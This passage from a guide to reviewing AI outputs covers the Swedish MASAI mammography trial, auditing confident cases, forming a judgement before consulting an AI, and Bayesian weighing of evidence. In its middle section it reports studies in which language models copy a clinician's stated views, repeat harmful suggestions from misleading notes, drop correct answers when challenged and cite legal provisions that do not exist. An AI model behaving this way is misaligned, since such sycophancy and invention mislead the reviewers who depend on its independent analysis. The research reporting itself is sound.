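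Xu and colleagues tried a simpler list on the questions where their AI was least confident. Participants saw the two answers the AI rated most likely, each with a brief explanation, and their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. This was a large improvement, but only slightly better than the 37.7% the AI scored alone.

Most of the gain came from accepting good suggestions. Participants' accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI's own answer was right and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, when it was wrong. They still adopted the AI's suggestion in 61% of the cases where its answer was wrong. The suggestions helped most when they were quick to check, for instance when they pointed to one event in a long story. On tedious questions, people tended to use them as a shortcut. Two candidates are therefore most useful where a reviewer can easily test one against the other.

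### Breast screening in Sweden

Routing has worked much better in breast screening. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden, although few are abnormal. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

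*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results, on missed cancers. It counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. The interval cancer counts are from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

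| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In the trial, radiologists supported by AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The fall in interval cancers is less certain. Lund University reports 12% fewer, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial did establish that the AI-supported method was no more than 20% worse on this measure, the margin the researchers had set in advance.

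Finding more cancers also doesn't necessarily save more lives. The AI group had 68 cancers that hadn't spread beyond where they started, compared with 45 in the other group, and some of these might never have caused harm. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* adds that the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that most of the radiologists were experienced.

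MASAI succeeded where Xu and colleagues' routing gained almost nothing, partly because it relied less on the AI's score. The score decided only whether a mammogram got a second reader, so a radiologist still read every mammogram, including any that the software confidently got wrong. Its reviewers were also specialists rather than laypeople recruited online. The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from routing, though, because the software also marked suspicious areas, which may have helped the radiologists.

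A Spanish trial gave the AI more responsibility. No radiologist read the mammograms it classed as low-risk, about two-thirds of the total (Allegretto, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*). According to cancer.fr (2026), the workload fell by 63.6% and the number of cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But recalls rose by 14.8%, more than the researchers had set as acceptable. These figures also can't show how many cancers were in the unread mammograms.

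More evidence will come from an English trial of nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Checking the confident answers too

An organisation that reviews only doubtful cases never learns how often its system is confidently wrong. In Norwegian screening data, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that only about 45% of interval cancers had the top AI score. The rest were in mammograms that MASAI's method would have given to a single reader. Some of those cancers were probably not visible yet, but someone would have to review the images again to find out which ones were visible.

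The remedy is to review a random sample of the cases the system would otherwise decide alone. Most of these reviews fail the rule when the insurer considers them individually, because a confident answer is usually right. They are still worth paying for because together they show whether *p* is as low as the system's confidence implies. The sample has to be random because reviewers who choose their own cases will tend to pick ones that look odd.

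If a random sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the insurer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Seventy error-free cases would put that limit just under the 4.4% threshold. Reviewing 300 would cost 4,500 euros and, if none contained errors, would put the limit below 1%.

The insurer shouldn't count every disagreement with a reviewer as an error by the system. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 2% of correct outputs would reject about six in a sample of 300 even if the system had made no mistakes. A second person should therefore settle the disagreements, preferably without knowing which answer came from the system.

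If the confirmed errors share a feature, such as involving newly built houses, the insurer can send all claims with that feature to a person, however high the system's confidence score. The insurer also needs a fresh sample after every software update, because the same cut-off can then select different cases. In the Norwegian data, the older version of the AI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer version gave it to 93.5%.

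## Forming your own view and questioning the AI's answer

A reviewer needs a way to use the AI's answer without simply adopting it. The steps below take several minutes per case, so they suit cases an office has chosen for careful review.

1. Write down a provisional judgement, the reasons for it, and what would change it.
2. Put the facts to the AI without revealing that judgement.
3. Compare the two answers and list the points on which they differ.
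4. Check those points against the original records.
5. Record the final decision and what, if anything, changed her mind.

Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, mostly with doctors, but apparently never all of it together. The evidence is strongest for hiding her view from the AI and mixed on whether she should answer first. There is hardly any evidence on keeping the record.

### Writing down a provisional judgement

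A few lines are enough, such as "I'm about 60% sure this was a repaid loan, because the money came in one payment. A payslip for that month would change my mind. I don't know whether she has a second job."

If you don't know the answer, it helps to write that down before you see the AI's, because people become less willing to admit it afterwards. One experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) compared participants who automatically saw AI advice with others who saw none. The advice reduced the share of questions on which people withheld judgement by 33 percentage points. It also reduced accuracy by 20 points, or by 13 when participants had something at stake.

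The best test of whether a person should answer before or after seeing the AI's analysis is *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 70 US clinicians an hour each to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its own analysis with the clinician's. The 27 clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, and scored 75%, which rose to 82% after they consulted the AI and revised their answers.

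The AI alone scored 90% according to the paper's summary and 87% according to its results section. Neither group scored higher, though the differences could be due to chance.

Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first did no worse than those who answered first. They were 3 points ahead overall, but this could easily be luck, since the trial was designed to detect a gap of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, they were 8.9 points ahead, with a plausible range of 1 to 16. Everett and colleagues call the whole trial exploratory, but it counts against any firm rule that people must always answer before seeing the AI's analysis.

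The trial doesn't quite test the procedure above, however. The clinicians who answered first then pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering their views, yet in a sample of 29 such cases, its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 matched cases where it hadn't seen them. These clinicians may have done slightly worse because the AI repeated their own ideas to them rather than because they had answered first, but the trial can't separate the two explanations.

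Committing to an answer may also make people stubborn. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%, after allowing for whether the person and the AI were right. The study had only 27 participants, and it measured confidence rather than the effect of writing an answer down. Still, it is a reason for people to note what would change their minds as well as what they think.

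The best reason for her to write down her answer before seeing the AI's is still that it leaves a record of her unaided view. An office also needs her independent answer if it wants to combine the two judgements numerically. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that combining them this way can work better than showing people the AI's advice. Looking at the AI's answer first is reasonable if time is short and the AI is known to be much more accurate than she is on this kind of case.

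Some reviewers already know part of the AI's answer when they start. The benefits investigator, for example, has a file because the system flagged it, but she can still read it before looking at the score and the stated reasons.

### Giving the AI the facts but not the conclusion

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured how far a doctor's opinion changes the AI's. They ran 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 21 variants of eight models, 20 times each, counting the same model with more or less reasoning as a separate variant. Each variant analysed the case alone, then with an expert's notes, and then with misleading notes. The expert's notes listed possible diagnoses, including the right one, and next steps. The misleading notes left out the right diagnosis and gave poor next steps.

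The models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often with the expert's notes than they did alone, and 5.4 points less often with the misleading notes. The improvement doesn't show that the models reasoned better, because they could have copied from the expert's list. In both conditions the models had instructions to do their own analysis and not to mimic the doctor, so those instructions are not enough to keep a doctor's notes from influencing the answer.

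This is why agreement is weak evidence once the AI knows what the reviewer thinks. If an AI that hasn't seen her view reaches the same conclusion in 80% of the cases where she is right and 20% of those where she is wrong, agreement is four times as likely when she is right, which is useful evidence. If the AI agrees in 95% and 80% of those cases after she reveals her view, agreement is only about 1.2 times as likely when she is right, so it should barely affect her confidence. These percentages are invented, but Lopez and colleagues found a shift in the same direction. They also point out that this copying is harder to notice than flattery, because the doctor's ideas come back as part of what looks like an independent analysis.

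Misleading notes affected some models much more than others. They lowered GPT-4o's score by 29.8 points and Llama 3.3's by 17.2, but had no clear effect on Gemini 3 Pro's. GPT-5's score fell by 10.4 points without reasoning and by 1.7 to 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings. More reasoning didn't help every model family, though, and these models are no longer the newest, so an office should test the one it uses. It can give the model a few old cases, each once alone and once with a wrong opinion attached.

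The wording of the request also affects the answer. Misleading notes had made GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash miss diagnoses they otherwise got right. Adding a statement that began "I am not confident in my reasoning" recovered those diagnoses and kept the benefit of expert notes. It was less reliable against dangerous advice, and GPT-5 still repeated many of the misleading notes' most harmful suggestions. *SWAY* (2026) summarises other experiments, which found that models agree with users much more when users make statements than when they ask questions, and more still when the statement is in the first person. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier work in which the user's stated confidence and the authority of a source also made a difference.

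The investigator should ask the AI "What could explain the £4,000 rise in this account, and which document would settle it?" rather than "I think this claimant is hiding wages. Do you agree?" It is best to ask in a new chat, because earlier messages may reveal her view.

She can keep her conclusion from the AI and still share the facts she knows. The AI can't take account of the brother's letter about the loan, for example, unless she includes it. She should also avoid sending only the pages that seem important, since her selection can reveal her theory as clearly as stating it would. Once she has saved the AI's independent answer, she can safely tell it her own view and ask for the best evidence against it.

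### Comparing the answers without arguing

If the two answers differ, challenging the AI to see whether it backs down is a poor test of which is right. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, asked four models 200 reasoning and maths questions and followed each answer with challenges such as "Are you sure?" Some models abandoned correct answers while others kept them, and their initial accuracy didn't fully explain the difference. Two small models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) gave up correct answers about 42% of the time under pressure, but moved from a wrong answer to the right one only about 13% of the time.

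Lopez and colleagues also tried proper arguments. They argued for the right diagnosis when a model had chosen the wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when it had chosen correctly.

| Model | Switched when the doctor was right | Switched when the doctor was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | about 27% | about 6% |
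| Qwen3 with reasoning | 12% | 7% |

If GPT-4o changes its answer when a reviewer disagrees, the reviewer learns almost nothing, because it does so for nearly everybody. GPT-5 with reasoning switched about four times as often when the doctor was right as when the doctor was wrong, so a switch is some evidence that the reviewer is right. But it also rejected nearly three-quarters of the correct arguments, so keeping its answer is weak evidence that she is wrong.

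A model is more likely to correct a wrong answer when it is given new evidence than when it is simply asked again. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested 81 wrong answers that a small model had already repeated once. Asking again over several turns corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing, but suggesting plausible wrong answers also led the model to abandon many correct ones. A sentence retrieved from a reference text corrected about 70% of errors when it contained the answer, and at most 12% when it didn't. These tests used short factual questions and mostly small models, so the percentages won't carry over to a long benefits file. Still, the reviewer should find the missing document before asking again.

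She can make better use of the comparison by listing the specific points where she and the AI differ, then checking each one. If she notes that the AI treated the £4,000 as wages and she treated it as a loan, she can check the bank statement and the brother's letter, whereas noting only that the AI concluded fraud and she concluded honesty gives her nothing to look up. She should also check anything in the AI's answer that she hadn't considered, even if the two conclusions match.

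### Checking the records and the cited sources

The AI's summary can't settle a dispute about what the case file contains. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI told one clinician that a patient had a fever. The clinician reread the case and found a temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold of 100.4°F (38°C). The AI then corrected itself, but a clinician working only from its summary would have had no reason to object.

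Citations can help with this check, but they can also mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with passages from its sources, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 errors and abandoned 23 right answers. No comparison group answered twice without the AI, so some of the gain may have come from thinking again.

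The table shows how the citations affected what physicians did when they and the AI disagreed.

| | No passage seemed to support the AI | At least one passage seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate (AI right, physician first wrong) | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Resistance rate (AI wrong, physician first right) | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The fall in resistance from 92% to 35% is based on only 48 decisions. The plausible ranges are 79% to 100% without apparent support and 17% to 53% with it, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The study also doesn't prove that the citations caused the fall. Some wrong answers may have been convincing regardless of the citations, leading physicians both to judge the passages more favorably and to give up their own answers.

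Citations can still help you judge an AI's answer. The AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians who rated them saw support in at least one passage, and on 65.8% of the others. But citations can mislead when a passage is on the right topic and doesn't establish the answer. Suppose a doctor is choosing between two types of rosacea, a skin condition, and the AI cites a page saying that rosacea causes facial redness. The page is genuine, but both types cause redness, so it gives her no reason to prefer one. A good test is to ask whether the passage would be just as true if the other answer were right.

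The reviewer also has to open the sources the AI cites. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access and found that only about half of the legal provisions they cited were correct. The rest were the wrong provision or didn't exist. A model that can search should invent fewer sources, but it can still cite a real rule that doesn't apply.

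### Asking again, or asking another model

If the AI calls the £4,000 wages in one new chat and a loan in the next, the reviewer knows that either the file doesn't settle the matter or the AI can't read it reliably. Repetition can also filter out stray suggestions. Lopez and colleagues kept only the next steps that a model recommended in more than half of its 20 runs. Without this filter, models repeated 32% of the potentially fatal suggestions in misleading notes. With it, they repeated 5%, and the filter still kept 73% of the helpful steps from the expert's notes.

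*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as one where a model's main answer and 15 further samples are all wrong in the same way. Asking the model the same question again can't expose such an error. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed results from 53 people on a graduate computing course who had put hard questions to several models 50 times each. In 77% of cases involving four-option science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. Its most common answer in those cases was right 52% of the time, hardly better than its 48% over all the science questions. Agreement was a better sign of correctness for some other models, but never a strong one.

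Models that reason before answering may be more likely to repeat a mistake. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same models with reasoning switched on and off. On one set of maths problems, switching reasoning on raised the smaller model's chance of giving matching wrong answers, when two answers to the same problem were both wrong, from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also made wrong answers rarer, so this is no reason to turn it off. But when such a model is wrong, asking it again is less likely to reveal the error.

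A different model usually isn't independent enough to provide a reliable second opinion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies.

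The earlier formula for averaging two forecasts extends to more answers. If the errors in *n* answers have an average correlation of *r*, those answers are worth about

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured *r* for rough numerical estimates by small models. It was 0.591 between different models and 0.906 between answers from the same model. Thirty answers from different models were therefore worth only 1.65 independent answers, and thirty from the same model would be worth 1.1. Larger models and other tasks will give different values of *r*, but even at 0.3, thirty answers would be worth only about three.

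Taking a vote among models can even lower accuracy. On the multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, the majority answer of the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a reviewer who saw all 15 answers wouldn't have known which model to believe. A second model is therefore most useful for suggesting an explanation that she and the first model missed. If all three agree, she can be somewhat more confident, but she still hasn't checked anything against the records.

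### Recording what changed her mind

The final note should give the decision, say whether it differs from her first judgement, and name any evidence that changed her mind. For example, a claimant or an appeals officer can examine the reason "Changed to loan after reading the brother's letter". The AI's answer is not a sufficient reason by itself unless the AI's record on similar cases justifies deferring to it, in which case the note should say that she deferred to the AI and give that record.

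There is little direct evidence for this step. The studies above recorded people's answers before and after advice, but didn't test whether keeping such notes improves later decisions. It plausibly would, given the earlier finding that people and AI did better together in experiments where participants learned the outcomes. A reviewer can hardly learn which of her reasons were good if she never wrote them down. An office can also use the notes to calculate her adoption and resistance rates once it knows the right answers.

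### A worked case

In this invented case, a claimant's form lists no earnings and £5,200 in savings, which is below the office's £10,000 limit. The system flags the claim. Before opening its reasons, the investigator reads the file and sees that a charity pays the claimant about £180 a month with the reference "VOL EXP". She writes: "Probably travel expenses for volunteering, 70% sure. A payslip from the charity would change my mind."

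She opens a new chat in the office's approved AI tool and gives it the form and the complete bank statements. She asks it to list everything in the statements that doesn't match the form, with possible explanations for each mismatch and the document that would settle it. She doesn't mention the flag or her own view.

The AI's answer describes the charity's payments as probable wages and cites the office's guidance. It also includes a £3,000 transfer, which the investigator had missed, to an account that isn't on the form.

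She opens the guidance and finds the sentence the AI quoted, which says that claimants must declare regular earnings. That would be just as true if the payments were expenses, so it doesn't show that they are earnings. She contacts the charity, which confirms that the claimant is a volunteer and sends expense claims that match the payments. She then finds the £3,000 transfer in the bank's own statement and asks the claimant about it. The claimant says the other account is hers and sends a statement showing a balance of £6,100, which brings her savings to £11,300.

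| Point | Investigator's first view | AI's answer | What settled it | Final view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity payments | Expenses, 70% sure | Probably wages | The charity's expense claims | Expenses |
| Second account | Missed it | Not on the form | The claimant's statement | Hers, and £1,300 over the limit |
| Deliberate fraud | Probably not | No answer | Nothing yet | Undecided |

The investigator was right about the payments, and the AI found the account. She records that the claimant is over the savings limit but doesn't make a finding of fraud, because nothing in the file shows whether the claimant left the account out on purpose. She arranges a call with the claimant to ask.

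## Weighing the output against other evidence

The investigator could settle the charity payments case because the charity had kept the expense claims. Often, though, no single document settles a case, and she has only a flag and a few facts that make fraud more or less likely. Probability theory has an exact rule for combining the flag and the facts, but it gives badly wrong answers if they come from the same records.

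### Updating the odds

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which set the chance that something is true against the chance that it is false. If 2 claims in 100 are fraudulent, the odds of fraud are 2 to 98. Bayes' rule, named after the 18th-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, is then

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The flag's likelihood ratio is 18 (90% ÷ 5%), so it turns odds of 2 to 98 into odds of 36 to 98. As a probability, that is 36 ÷ (36 + 98), or about 27%, which matches the result from counting the claims.

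Suppose the investigator now compares the claimant's form with an employer's payroll data and finds that the earnings don't match. In the office's old cases, 60% of fraudulent claims had such a mismatch, and so did 10% of honest ones, often because an employer had filed late. The likelihood ratio is 6, so if the mismatch is independent of the flag, the odds of fraud rise to 216 to 98, or a probability of 69%.

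A check that finds nothing is evidence too. If the payroll data match, the ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.90, or 0.44, and the probability falls from 27% to 14%. An investigator who counts only the checks that find something will accuse too many people.

A reviewer should count the base rate only once. If a well-calibrated system rates a claim "27% likely to be fraudulent", that figure already reflects how rare fraud is, so the reviewer should start from 27% and update it with new evidence. Lowering it because most claimants are honest would count the base rate twice. But if the system was calibrated somewhere with a different rate of fraud, its percentages need correcting before anyone uses them.

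### Counting the same evidence twice

The 69% figure assumes that, among honest claims, mismatches are as common in flagged claims as in unflagged ones, and that the same is true among fraudulent claims. This assumption fails if the system itself uses payroll data, because many honest people will then be flagged for having payroll data that don't match.

The table compares two systems that both flag 180 fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones.

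| | Flagged fraudulent claims with a mismatch | Flagged honest claims with a mismatch | Chance of fraud, given a flag and a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system doesn't use payroll data | 108 of 180 (60%) | 49 of 490 (10%) | 69% |
| The system uses payroll data | 117 of 180 (65%) | 255 of 490 (52%) | 31% |

With the second system, the mismatch has a likelihood ratio of only 0.65 ÷ 0.52 = 1.25, so finding it should raise the investigator's estimate from 27% to 31%. If she multiplies by 6 anyway, she will think that about seven in ten of these claimants are cheating, when only about three in ten are. This double counting is hard to notice because she did check the claim and did find a discrepancy.

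*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who adds a test result to an AI recommendation that had already taken it into account. The paper mathematically models a person who always treats the AI's output as independent of what she knows. The results depend on what share of the AI's information is redundant given hers.

With little overlap, she benefits even from a weak AI. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes her decisions worse, because the double counting does more harm than the new information does good. A stronger AI can make up for this. With high overlap, either she or the AI should decide alone, however strong the AI is. In every case, the AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and she doesn't get better at using it. These results follow from the model's assumptions, so they don't show how much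 overlap any real job has.

In this model, an AI can also be more useful to a doctor than it is by itself. Suppose a disease affects 1 patient in 1,000, and treatment is justified only if the patient is more likely than not to have it. An AI's reading of the blood tests has a likelihood ratio of 50, which raises the probability to just under 5%. The doctor's examination, which was not part of the AI's input, also has a ratio of 50. Neither would justify treatment alone, but together they raise the probability to 71%.

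### Finding out what the system has used

The first step is to ask the vendor for a list of the records the system receives. The list can confirm that these records overlap with the other evidence, but it can't rule out an overlap, because a system that never receives payroll data may still receive bank deposit records, which contain much of the same information.

If the office can run the system itself, it can copy a claim, remove the mismatch, and see whether the score changes. A better method is for the investigator to take old flagged claims whose true status the office knows, and count how often the mismatch appears in the fraudulent ones and in the honest ones. This gives her the ratio she needs without the vendor's help, and it also catches indirect overlap. She has to use only flagged claims, because the 60% and 10% came from all claims and would give her the same wrong answer again.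 Even a small sample helps. If she finds mismatches in 33 of 50 fraudulent claims and 26 of 50 honest ones, the true ratio is probably between 0.9 and 1.8, far below 6.

With a chatbot, she knows which documents she supplied. Its opinion of those documents may help her notice something she overlooked, but it isn't independent evidence of what happened.

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* tested whether this kind of knowledge helps. Participants forecast demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's forecasts. They tended to mix their own forecast with the algorithm's in a fixed proportion, whether or not they had useful information that the algorithm lacked, and this raised their error by between 20% and 61%. In a second experiment, showing people which information the algorithm used cut the error by 25%, even though they couldn't see how it worked. A third experiment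 cut the error by 34% by steering people away from averaging and towards adjusting the algorithm's forecast only for information that they alone had.

The investigator can do the same with a reliable score. She starts from that score, sets aside every fact the system has already used, and adjusts it using only the remaining evidence.

### Combining two numerical estimates

Some decisions depend on a quantity. Suppose the office needs to know how many hours a month a self-employed claimant works. The investigator estimates 60 and the AI estimates 80. If she gives the AI a weight of *w* and her own estimate the remaining 1 − *w*, the combined error is *w* times the AI's error plus (1 − *w*) times hers. The weight that makes the average squared error as small as possible is

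*w* = (*h*² − *r* *h* *a*) ÷ (*h*² + *a*² − 2 *r* *h* *a*)

Here *h* is her typical error (the square root of the average squared error on past cases), *a* is the AI's, and *r* is the correlation between their errors. The formula assumes that neither estimate is consistently too high or too low. If the AI has overestimated by eight hours on average, she should subtract eight hours from its estimate before using it. She must use the estimate she made before seeing the AI's, since a later one would already partly reflect it.

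Suppose her typical error is 10 hours and the AI's is 6.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the AI | Combined estimate | Typical error at the best weight | Typical error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 75 hours | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 76 hours | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 80 hours | 6.0 | 7.2 |

If the errors are unrelated, her estimate should get about a quarter of the weight, even though it is much less accurate than the AI's. Her estimate adds nothing when the correlation equals the smaller typical error divided by the larger one, here 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6. At higher correlations, the formula gives the AI's estimate a weight of more than 1, which puts the combined estimate beyond the AI's and further from hers. That is correct in theory but depends heavily on knowing *r* exactly, so in practice she should just use the AI's estimate.

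In the second and third rows, taking the simple average of the two estimates does worse than using the AI's estimate alone, which has a typical error of 6.

An office will rarely know *r* well. If it measured a correlation of 0.3 on 30 past cases, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to 0.6, a range that includes every correlation in the table. But the exact weight matters little. With a weight of 0.82, her typical error would be 5.2 hours if the true correlation were 0 and 6.2 hours if it were 0.6, in both cases at most a fifth of an hour more than with the best weight.

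### What radiologists did with an accurate AI

Bayes' rule describes how people should combine evidence. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) measured how 227 professional radiologists combined it. The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients, and for each possible condition gave a probability and recommended for or against follow-up. They saw some X-rays alone, some with an AI's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. Some radiologists read the same patients' X-rays with and without the AI, usually at least two weeks apart, which showed how far the AI moved each reading. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the study used the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

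The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Combining its probabilities with theirs in the best possible way would have beaten 86% of them, so there was something to gain. Yet seeing the AI's probabilities didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. They didn't ignore the AI, since their answers moved about 18% closer to its figures. They did better when it was confident that a condition was absent and worse when it was unsure. The clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced their error by 4%. The AI was no clearly more useful with the history than without it. (Angelova and colleagues, writing before the paper's 2025 revision, had described a benefit only when radiologists had both.)

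One of the two mistakes Agarwal and colleagues found was that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. In the model that best fitted their answers, the AI's evidence had a weight of 0.26 and their own view 0.87, when both should have been 1. These weights are exponents in the odds calculation, so a likelihood ratio of 18 from the AI would have had the effect of a ratio of about 2.

The radiologists also treated the AI's probability as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a condition is rare and the AI gives it a 30% chance. Taken alone, that is a reason to be more suspicious. But a radiologist may have already allowed for the same shadow on the image, and then a middling figure from an accurate AI can be a reason to be less suspicious. When the AI's figure was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their probabilities, but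 using the AI correctly would have lowered them.

The second mistake, treating shared evidence as independent, did the damage. Agarwal and colleagues prove that someone who weighs her own information correctly and only underweights the AI can't end up worse off for seeing its output, though she loses some of its value. Someone who treats shared evidence as independent can move her judgment in the wrong direction, and the researchers estimate that this applied to 21.5% of the readings. In those readings, the AI increased the average error by 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas correct use would have reduced it by 0.083.

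Given how the radiologists behaved, the best arrangement was for either the AI or a radiologist to decide most cases alone. The radiologists had seen 50 examples of the AI's output beforehand but had no long experience with it, and the AI was an image classifier from 2019. Training might correct both mistakes, but the experiment didn't test this.

People can also underuse an AI because they overrate their own knowledge. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had online participants judge whether statements were true after seeing an AI's probabilities. The participants gave those probabilities about the right weight, but they responded too little to the AI because they were far too confident in what they already knew. Telling such people that the AI is accurate would probably achieve little, but showing them how often they had been wrong might do more.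 The researchers also estimated the effect of replacing the older GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol. The best arrangement would still send some statements to people, but it would barely be more accurate than the AI alone.

### How far people move towards advice

Psychologists have studied the same problem with simpler tasks for decades. A participant estimates a number, sees an adviser's estimate, and may revise her own. The weight of advice is

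(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the investigator starts at 60 hours, sees the AI's 80 and settles on 68, the weight is 0.4. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) puts the average in this research at 39%.

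For two equally accurate and independent estimates, the best weight is 50%, so people usually move too little towards advice. They lose more accuracy when the adviser is better than they are. If the investigator in the example moved 39% of the way towards the AI's estimate, with a correlation of 0.3, her typical error would be 7.2 hours, compared with 10 on her own and 6 for the AI alone. Ordinary caution about advice is therefore enough to produce the pattern in the 106 experiments described earlier, in which people did better with AI than without it but worse than the better of the two alone.

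An average of 39% doesn't mean that most people move 39% of the way. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, analysed more than 100,000 responses from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, but people often kept their first answer, and in some studies they did this more often than they compromised. They seldom adopted the advice completely, although that may be the right response when an AI is accurate.

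Studies conflict on whether people trust an algorithm less than a person. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) summarises the best-known evidence for aversion, from Dietvorst and colleagues in 2015. People avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it clearly outperformed human judgement. In contrast, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that laypeople followed the same advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and when they had forecasting expertise, both of which are usually true of a reviewer.

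*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants to explain the conflict. People modestly preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and that the decision didn't need tailoring to an individual (a difference of 0.27, on a scale where 0.2 is small and 0.5 medium). Otherwise they preferred humans, by 0.50. People will often prefer a human for decisions about someone's benefits or treatment, because they feel that such decisions should be tailored to the individual.

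How much people rely on AI over human advice also depends on who the human is. In an experiment in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024), students relied more on ChatGPT than on other students when estimating how much of a news article a person had written. By contrast, the Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes studies of health and financial decisions in which people moved further towards a human expert's advice than towards an AI's. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants moved their forecasts 41% of the way towards a personal AI's advice and 44% towards a human expert's, a very small difference.

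People's opinions of an adviser are a poor guide to how they use its advice. Participants in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) rated AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but they donated about the same amounts to charity after AI advice, human advice or no advice. An office that wants to know whether its staff give a system's output the right weight should therefore compare their answers before and after they see it, rather than ask how much they trust the system.

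### When there are no numbers

Most offices have no table of likelihood ratios. The same reasoning still works with rough guesses, provided that the reviewer writes them down.

1. Start with how often this kind of output has been right. If nobody knows, start with how common the problem is among similar cases.
2. List the evidence, and group items that come from the same source or that the system has already used.
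3. For each group, imagine 100 flagged claimants who are cheating and 100 who are honest, and guess how many of each would show this evidence.
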